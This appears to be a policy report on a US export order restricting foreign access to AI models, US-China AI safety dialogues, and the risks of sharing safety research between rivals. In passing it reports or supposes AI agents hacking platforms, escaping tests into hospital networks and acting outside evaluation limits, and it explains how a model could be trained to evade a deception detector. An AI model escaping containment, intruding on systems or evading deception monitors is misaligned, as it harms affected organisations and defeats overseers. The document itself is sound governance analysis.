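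Neither power fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. The Export Control Reform Act sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

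The larger difficulty is that both powers apply only to exports. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's computers run the model and return text, but the model weights stay where they are. To call this an export, the department has to show that the model is an item under its control and that a reply releases it.

Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The legal definition of technology also requires that it be needed to develop, produce or use something, and Lutnick's letter did not specify what the models were needed for. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt software already widely available. That argument seems weaker, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy of it.

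On the second point, the department's own advice was an obstacle. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that a company renting out computing power is not exporting, because it sends the user no goods, software or technology. The company therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 the bureau added that foreign technicians could maintain a cloud provider's servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data stored there. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then said that foreigners who use a program on an American server without downloading it have not received an export of software.

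The deemed export rule's exemption for object code also weakens the department's case, because it applies even though an engineer can sometimes, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code. Harvard Law Review compares this with distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If sharing object code is not a release despite the chance of reconstruction, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

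### The government's best argument

The department has a better case if it relies on the content of the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that gave a foreign user such information might be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it.

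The old opinions do not rule this out. The 2009 opinion dealt with customers who ran programs on their own data and whose activity the provider could not see, whereas an AI company's model generates new content for the user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that the 2011 opinion did not address a provider that releases its own controlled technology to foreigners other than its maintenance staff. In 2014 the bureau wrote that "there may be export of technology" even where there was no export of software.

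The government can then defend a complete ban as prevention. If the safeguards sometimes fail and the company cannot tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian student, only a ban on all foreigners reliably keeps dangerous answers from the officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

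But this argument justifies controlling certain answers much better than controlling all of them. A foreigner who asked Fable 5 to summarise a contract received nothing that could help in a cyberattack. Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers, and an answer that nobody has requested yet gives at most potential access to technology, which the bureau said in 2016 was not a release. The argument also depends on how badly the safeguards had failed, which is disputed.

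The legal case for the order was stronger for employees who could open the weights themselves, because giving someone the weights probably does release technology. A narrower letter covering only the weights would have been easier to defend in court. It would also have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary users.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill already in Congress would give the department clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

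Supporters of the bill mainly want to stop Chinese companies from using, over the internet, advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, calls the current situation a dangerous loophole. The Senate had not passed the bill when the group published the endorsement on 25 June, during the dispute over Anthropic.

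Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think the department lacks this power today. The bill is suggestive evidence of that, but legislators also write bills to settle doubts, and a vote in one chamber does not bind a judge. The bill would also cover only items already subject to export controls, so the department would still have to show that a model is such an item.

### The lawsuit

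Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). It also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects from sanctions but not from export controls. That claim would matter only if the government defended the order under the sanctions statute.

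Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling or settlement has been publicly reported since. Courts usually decline to decide whether to lift an order that no longer exists, so the case may well end without a ruling on whether model access is an export.

### What safety researchers lost

The best-documented loss was that Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days, while their American colleagues could. DW, citing The New York Times, noted that the order could also affect staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom. Anthropic did not say in its two public statements how many employees were affected or how many of them worked on safety.

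Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic had a new filter ready within about two weeks, so the order did not prevent the fix. It is not known whether the fix took longer because foreign staff could not use the models.

The order did not cover Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, because his green card makes him a "US person". Widely shared rumours that he could not use his own company's models were wrong (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*).

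The UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Those tests took place before the order, but after 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to give the institute further access. No public account describes a British test that stopped because of this requirement.

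British and American government testers continued to work together after the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that on 23 July the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The assessment compared Kimi K3 with leading American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off. A new order could forbid that kind of access.

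British access to Anthropic's next model was worse. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute for testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No source shows that the June order, which had ended two months earlier, caused the decision. In the same period the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

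American agencies had more access after the dispute than before it. Anthropic promised them expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their evaluators, and computing power for their research. It made no comparable promise to foreign evaluators when the order ended, and said only that it was coordinating with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and international cyber defence partners.

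Academics studying Fable 5 lost access to it for 18 days, wherever they lived. Researchers can't always substitute another model, particularly when they are studying how a particular model behaves. Still, 18 days is short by academic standards, and no project is known to have been abandoned. The protests came mainly from cyber defenders. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

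Anthropic responded to the order by inviting security researchers to report further weaknesses. The order might instead have made companies warier of outside testing, since a report by outside researchers had led to a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. With a common scale, officials and companies might at least use the same measurements in a future dispute.

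### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said the order would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China (Fortune (2026)). No departure figures support this so far. The prediction is plausible because the order followed an earlier, similar proposal. Administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the proposal out of a June executive order, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

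A general rule of that kind would give many people reason to worry. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. That includes many who have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom such a rule would not cover.

Foreign safety staff also face export restrictions that predate the order and outlast it. When someone tests whether an unreleased model can help with chemical or biological weapons, the model may give them controlled information. Just Security explains that a Chinese citizen in such a job may need an individual licence and must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. If the model's answers fall under the separate American rules on military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A company may therefore keep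 its Chinese researchers off weapons tests, even if they can use its models for everything else.

### Why the rule caught allies

Export controls normally distinguish between countries, so a technology that needs a licence for China may not need one for Canada. Lutnick's order removed that distinction. A British citizen on a work visa lost access while a Chinese citizen with a green card kept it, even though immigration status is a poor guide to whether someone works for a foreign intelligence service.

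The government had a practical reason to include allies. A ban limited to Chinese and Russian citizens would have burdened allies less, but it would have been easier to evade, because someone working for Chinese intelligence can open an account from London or use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company that builds a model into its own tools may have to work out which foreign employees and contractors can reach it, even indirectly.

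Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude that the United States can withdraw access to its models within days, regardless of alliances. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a reserve. Since Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, safety researchers in allied countries who followed that advice might study Chinese systems more and American ones less. Their findings would be useful, but American models would have fewer independent critics.

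### Whether the precedent has spread

No second order against foreign access to a model appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because is-informed letters can be confidential and a company that received one might comply without saying so. The department's November rule on remote computing controls the supply of chips to data centres and does not treat a prompt as an export.

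The department has not given up this power. The withdrawal covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Just Security warned in July that the department could still take similar action against any company's future models. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a general control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance whether a model was likely to need a licence.

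An informal government request can restrict access in much the same way as an export order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI did so at the government's request, without an export order, and described the limit as short-term. A foreign laboratory left off such a list has no export licence to apply for.

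## Official and unofficial dialogues on AI safety

The rules restrict dialogues less than conferences or joint tests, because a conversation requires neither a controlled model nor a reviewed paper. Even so, the American and Chinese governments have held few talks on AI. They met once in 2024 and again in September 2026, and most contact between those meetings was among scientists, former officials and other experts.

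### From Geneva to Beijing

At their California summit in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement, and no second round took place while Biden was in office.

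The United States and China co-sponsored each other's United Nations resolutions on AI in 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", so the new element was China's public agreement. Neither side offered a way to verify compliance, which would be very hard without access to the other's nuclear command systems.

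Donald Trump and Xi discussed the idea of AI talks again in Beijing in May 2026. Chow reported that they had agreed to a new round but announced few details, while Lim and Kok wrote that they had discussed a dialogue without formalising it. Most likely, the leaders agreed in principle and left the format and date for later.

### The September 2026 talks

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier talks in Geneva, but economic officials led these, at the same meetings where they negotiated over tariffs.

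Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the U.S. and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but gave no details. Four days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Within hours, Xi stood beside Trump and said AI must always remain under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

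On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both. The leaders had therefore agreed to talk, but not to any safety measure that either country would have to take.

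The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). Two days after the announcement, the Chinese foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though it was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China had also launched its World AI Cooperation Organisation in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

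### What would count as an incident

The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several incidents from that summer, including OpenAI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July and Anthropic models that compromised three other organisations. It also reports that testers found Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acting outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation. The United States and China have both had incidents that they might need to explain.

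If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese university's computers during a test, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by American intelligence. A quick call could correct the mistake, but only if the company had noticed the intrusion and told Washington, and if someone in Beijing with enough authority answered. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a system for such calls would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. He thinks it could work without strategic trust, because each side would only have to accept that both are vulnerable.

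Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the proposed notification system is achievable but doubts the two governments would use it effectively. The proposal also leaves out companies, which will often be the first to learn of an incident.

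Including companies on the line would raise legal problems that a line between governments may avoid. If Moonshot found an unpublished software flaw while investigating an escaped model, China's rules on such flaws would stop it from sending the details to an American hospital that used the software. An American company might release export-controlled technology if it explained to a Chinese company how its agents had escaped. A bare warning that an attack was accidental would be much easier to send.

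### The Shenzhen meeting and after

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The setting was friendly despite new friction over chip restrictions and a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

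Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording varied. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target during an ordinary battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Bessent cited no joint text that would show which version the leaders had agreed to.

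In that account, he also did not say whether the AI dialogue itself had met or whether the alert channel had opened. It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Experts at a Brookings Institution event in October had hoped the November round would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and provide a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which each side would discuss a few incidents, including some already public, before negotiating what it had to disclose. This would avoid most problems with secrecy and export controls. Each side would also learn less from the other, though officials could still learn how their counterparts judge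 an incident.

### Unofficial dialogues

Four unofficial or partly official efforts have brought American and Chinese experts together repeatedly or produced a substantial shared document:

| Effort | Who takes part | Who hosts or pays | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Former officials, retired officers and scholars | The two institutions, with support from private foundations | Several places, and online during the pandemic |
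| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), since 2023 | Senior AI scientists and governance experts | The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, with local partners | Near Oxford, then Beijing, Venice and Shanghai |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More than 100 researchers from 11 countries | The Singaporean government | Singapore |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | About 100 experts, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments | The British government | Mostly written remotely |

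The Brookings and Tsinghua group deals with AI and national security, including military uses. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue on these subjects to describe shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological dangers. The group's work has included a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American proposing talks on preventing accidents and a Chinese colleague expecting talks on national defence may not notice until late in the meeting that they mean different things.

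IDAIS concentrates on extreme dangers from advanced AI. Its best-known statement, issued in Beijing in March 2024 and signed by Western and Chinese scientists, proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Under these, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or persistently deceive its makers. In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare for emergencies, partly through incident reporting. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called on developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

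These statements contain little about chip controls or the military uses of AI. That makes them easier to sign, since a Chinese scientist who endorsed American chip controls, or an American who condemned them, would be taking sides in a dispute between their governments. But it also means scientists can agree on every red line without addressing the main political obstacles.

The Singapore Consensus is narrower still and leaves out policy. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions met in April 2025, when a large machine learning conference had already brought many of them to Singapore. They agreed on research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The document lists problems on which competitors might sensibly cooperate, but it does not commit any government or company to fund the work.

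Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it. It resembles a scientific review more than a dialogue. It summarises evidence about general-purpose AI, makes no policy recommendations and leaves out systems built for narrow tasks, including many weapons. China nominated an adviser to the expert panel. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States took part in the first full edition but declined to endorse the second.

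Companies have joined less public talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice the previous year. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. These talks can include people who build the most advanced models, but outsiders learn about them only if someone talks to a journalist.

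### How the rules affect these meetings

None of the first four IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. Singapore is a practical venue because Americans don't need a visa to visit and, since February 2024, Chinese citizens haven't needed one either. Organisers also consider cost, convenience and whether there is a willing host, so the venues alone don't prove that visa rules drove the choice. Even in a neutral country, Chinese guests may still need permission to leave home, and American export law still applies to the American participants.

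The exclusion of listed institutions is a more concrete difficulty. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the IDAIS meeting in March 2024. A year later, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, alleging that it had developed AI models and chips for defence purposes. The AI developer Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The department listed it in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces.

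Americans may still meet staff from both organisations and discuss public research. The main effect of the listings may be on who gets invited, because organisers who are unsure what the listings forbid can invite someone else. No public evidence shows that IDAIS has excluded either organisation. The listings still put American scientists in the awkward position of seeking safety commitments from organisations that their own government treats as security threats.

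Company researchers have to be especially careful about what they say. An employee may need a lawyer's approval before explaining an unpublished test to Chinese colleagues, even in a closed meeting. The easiest rule for a company is to let staff discuss only published work. If every company did this, the participants with the most recent knowledge would add little to what the others could already read.

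Joint statements carry a different legal risk under influence registration laws, so organisers need a record of who proposed each recommendation and who paid for the meeting. The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy and the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so both avoid much of this risk. The published statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) call for government action and name the signatories but not the donors. A full list of donors would help answer suspicions about foreign money, but it would also give hostile legislators more names to investigate.

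### Accusations against organisers

AI policy groups can be suspected of foreign influence without having any contact with China. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Attorney General about foreign influence on American AI policy. He questioned whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, had been politically active in the United States without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). His complaint was about European ideas on regulation. No prosecution is known to have followed.

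An investigation can also end someone's part in a dialogue even if it leads to no charges. John Allen, a retired Marine general, led the American side of the Brookings and Tsinghua project in its early years. He resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022 after news that the FBI was investigating whether he had secretly lobbied for Qatar, which he denied. The investigation had nothing to do with China or AI, and the Justice Department closed it in early 2023 without charging him.

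These examples involve an American ally and a close partner. Organisers who work with China would presumably face harsher questions, particularly now that members of Congress want to end most research ties with listed Chinese institutions. Chinese participants also have to worry about China's espionage law.

The danger is probably greatest for small non-profits. Brookings can pay lawyers and survive bad publicity, whereas a group with ten staff and two donors might lose its funding after one hostile letter. No one has counted the groups that have abandoned a meeting for this reason.

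### The case against talking

Some of the best evidence for critics of dialogue comes from its supporters. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that without talks the United States would lose the ability to understand China's "vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it", Chow reported. If both sides attend talks to find each other's weaknesses, each has good reason to send people who know little or have orders to say nothing.

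The leading country usually has more to lose from such an exchange, but the American lead has shrunk. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by China Daily, estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% early in the year. Benchmarks do not measure everything, and the American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Still, as the gap narrows, each country can learn more from the other.

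Talks might also delay new American restrictions on China. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, according to Roytburg, and the AI dialogue is part of the same trade consultations. An American official who wanted to keep the dialogue going might postpone a new restriction, and China would gain from the delay even if the dialogue achieved nothing.

Recent events only partly support this worry. The prospect of talks did not stop the Commerce Department from tightening its chip rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But trade bargaining has affected export controls before. The suspension of the Entity List's affiliates rule expires on 10 January 2027, the same day as the current trade truce. That concession appears to belong to the wider trade deal, not the AI dialogue, though it shows why critics dislike having the same officials negotiate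 both.

The charge of propaganda is easier to support. Roytburg notes that Xi's remarks on human control closely resembled language used at a UN Security Council meeting the day before, and let Beijing present itself as the responsible power. Trump used the same summit to claim that China shared his reluctance to regulate. Both leaders could therefore cite the dialogue to support positions they already held.

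Former officials mostly reply that these are reasons to limit the talks, not to avoid them. Chu called dialogue a matter of national "self-preservation". Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model for AI at this stage because the sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic.

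This is a fairly strong answer to the charge of intelligence gathering, because governments can choose what to disclose and would spy on each other anyway. It is a weaker answer to the charge of delay. The German Marshall Fund article favours talks but says recent contact between the two governments has produced little but frustration. If that continues, critics can reasonably ask how many more rounds it should take to get results.

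### Whether any dialogue changed a policy or practice

Claims that the dialogues succeed come mainly from participants. Sun, who sees the notification system as a step forward, works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Participants know best what happened, but they have a reason to think their time was well spent, and outsiders can check little because the meetings are private.

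The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest official result. It changed China's public position but may not have changed how China controls its weapons. Experts had discussed limits on military AI in unofficial meetings for years beforehand, and may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the idea. But American officials had their own policy to promote and could have proposed the statement without help from a think tank.

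The incident channel may also have come from unofficial dialogue. IDAIS called for incident reporting in Venice two years before Bessent's proposal. However, several other people had made similar suggestions, and governments have used emergency lines since the Cold War. The summer's hacking incidents explain the timing more simply.

The idea of red lines is the dialogues' most plausible influence on safety practice. Two months after the IDAIS statement in Beijing, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to define risks they would consider intolerable. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also used red lines in their framework for managing risks. The idea did not originate with the dialogue, because American companies had begun to set danger thresholds in 2023, before the Beijing meeting. But the dialogue may have spread it among Chinese researchers.

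The two scientific documents have produced fewer visible results. They give American and Chinese researchers a common description of the problems, which should make later work easier, but neither is publicly known to have led to a joint American and Chinese safety test. Chan argues that Chinese experts need a "green light from the top" before they can engage seriously. If he is right, the official dialogue may matter most because it gives Chinese scientists permission to join the unofficial ones.

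## Which safety findings rivals can share at acceptable risk

A government that lets its scientists meet a rival's scientists still has to decide which findings they may share. The rules on exports, funding and influence are of limited help, because they depend largely on who the partner is, who pays and whether the work will be published. Bucknall and colleagues instead assess the research itself. They describe four ways joint safety work could harm a participating country, and rate four areas of research for each risk.

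### Four risks of working together

Safety research can make AI systems more capable everywhere. Some safety methods improve performance directly, while others make a system reliable enough to use when its owner would otherwise have held it back. These side effects are called capability externalities. In some cases they may be a reason not to do the research at all, even without a rival's involvement.

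Joint work can also help a country's rival more than the country itself, through the results or through any knowledge and equipment the leading country contributes.

Some projects expose secrets unrelated to how AI works. Researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to them, so a joint study would show the networks' weak points to the rival.

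Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or use borrowed computers for another purpose.

### How the four research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues give these ratings:

| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Greater gain for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance for the partner to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
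| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Rivals can share verification work at acceptable risk because verification checks a claim that one side has already made. An inspector need not discover anything new to confirm that a model learned from a declared dataset. The two sides can also agree beforehand what an inspection will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

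The risks of cooperating on verification come mostly from the hardware. Designing a chip that reports how its owner uses it may require detailed knowledge of existing chips, and an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips will also see its security measures. A partner could also build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

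Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their main problem is political, since states and companies use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

Jointly built infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries buy for safety experiments could also train a military system, and connecting it to national facilities might reveal how those work. Sharing the cluster does make secret misuse easier to notice. Simple testing software is much less risky, and the British AI Security Institute already publishes its own package, Inspect, for public use.

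Evaluations are difficult to share because a good test draws out the most a model can do. Researchers found some years ago that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. The instruction helps testers find a model's limits, but developers have also used it to improve their products. If a test scores a dangerous ability numerically, anyone trying to build that ability can use the score to track their progress. Weapons tests also contain knowledge that governments guard, but tests for false or biased answers do not.

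These ratings are judgements, and some of the raters work to promote cooperation. One of the two lead researchers works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters with China and keep to subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. The two works therefore agree about protocols but not about verification, much of which is technical.

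Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out benefits. A project can therefore get a good rating in the table simply because it has little to teach. For example, a protocol that restated common knowledge would get a better rating than a joint test that prevented a disaster.

### Five findings

Governments and laboratories usually have to decide whether to share a particular finding, and findings within one area can differ a great deal. Two important kinds of safety research, reading a model's inner workings and training it to behave better, fall largely outside the four areas, but the same four risks apply to them. The ratings below use the scale of Bucknall and colleagues with "high" added, but the ratings themselves are not theirs. Each rating assumes that the finding is unpublished.

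| Finding | More capable AI everywhere | Greater gain for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance for the partner to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for detecting deception, developed on an open-weight model | Minimal/moderate | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate |
| Training technique that also improves performance | High | High if the rival lacks it | Minimal | Minimal |
| Biological-risk test set with answers | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | High | Moderate |
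| Incident report | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate until someone fixes the flaw |
| Way to verify computing use | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal for the method, moderate for an inspection | Minimal/moderate |

**Detecting deception.** Suppose a team trains a small program to detect, from a language model's internal activity, when an answer contradicts information the model holds. The team uses an open-weight model, so its paper reveals no company's secrets. The detector doesn't make the model more capable, though it might help a developer sell a more trustworthy product.

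The main danger is that a developer who knows how the detector works can train a model until the detector stops raising alarms, whether or not the deception has stopped. A state that planned to inspect its rival's models with the detector would therefore have a reason to keep its final version private. But the rival's own developers also want to know when their models deceive them, and sharing the method for that purpose carries very little risk. If the team had used an unreleased model, it could repeat the experiment on an open one and share that version.

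Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how much safety research can also improve a model's capabilities. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with this technique to those of a model trained without it that was more than 100 times larger. A state that wanted to keep its lead would have had good reason to withhold the technique.

Secrecy would have been hard to maintain, however, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017. Once a technique is public, explaining it to a rival gives away little more. Whether to share an unpublished technique depends on how soon the rival would find it independently. A two-year lead might be worth protecting, but keeping a technique secret for only three months gains little and leaves the rival's models less safe during that time.

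A biological-risk test set usually has questions, correct answers and a scoring guide. The answers are the most dangerous part, because a correct answer to a question about growing a pathogen is a set of instructions. The questions also reveal which steps experts consider hardest.

A state with its own specialists would probably learn little about biology from a rival's set of test questions. The greater danger is that the questions would leak to people who have no specialists, and every extra institution that holds a copy makes a leak more likely. A leak would also spoil the test. Two rivals could more safely share a protocol covering which kinds of task they test and what result would make them delay a release. Each side could then write its own questions.

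Bucknall and colleagues count reporting standards among the protocols, but an actual incident report can be more sensitive than the standard it follows. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital's computers. A warning that gave only the time, the systems affected and the fact that nobody ordered the attack would reveal little.

A fuller report would describe the software flaw that the agent used and the safeguard that failed. The rival could exploit the flaw until the hospital repaired it, and could learn what the agent could do. The technical details would be much less useful to an attacker after the repair, so the company could send the bare facts at once and the details later. Some political risk would remain, because a rival could publish the report to embarrass the sender.

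*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would depend on checking how much computing each data centre does. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and prohibit keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

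A rough calculation shows why such limits could work. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run project might achieve half of that. Sixteen chips would then perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a banned run would take them:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about four years

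A cheat who wanted results sooner would need many more chips, which are harder to hide. Teaching a rival how to make these checks would not help it build a better model. Carrying out the checks is more sensitive. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips at first, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

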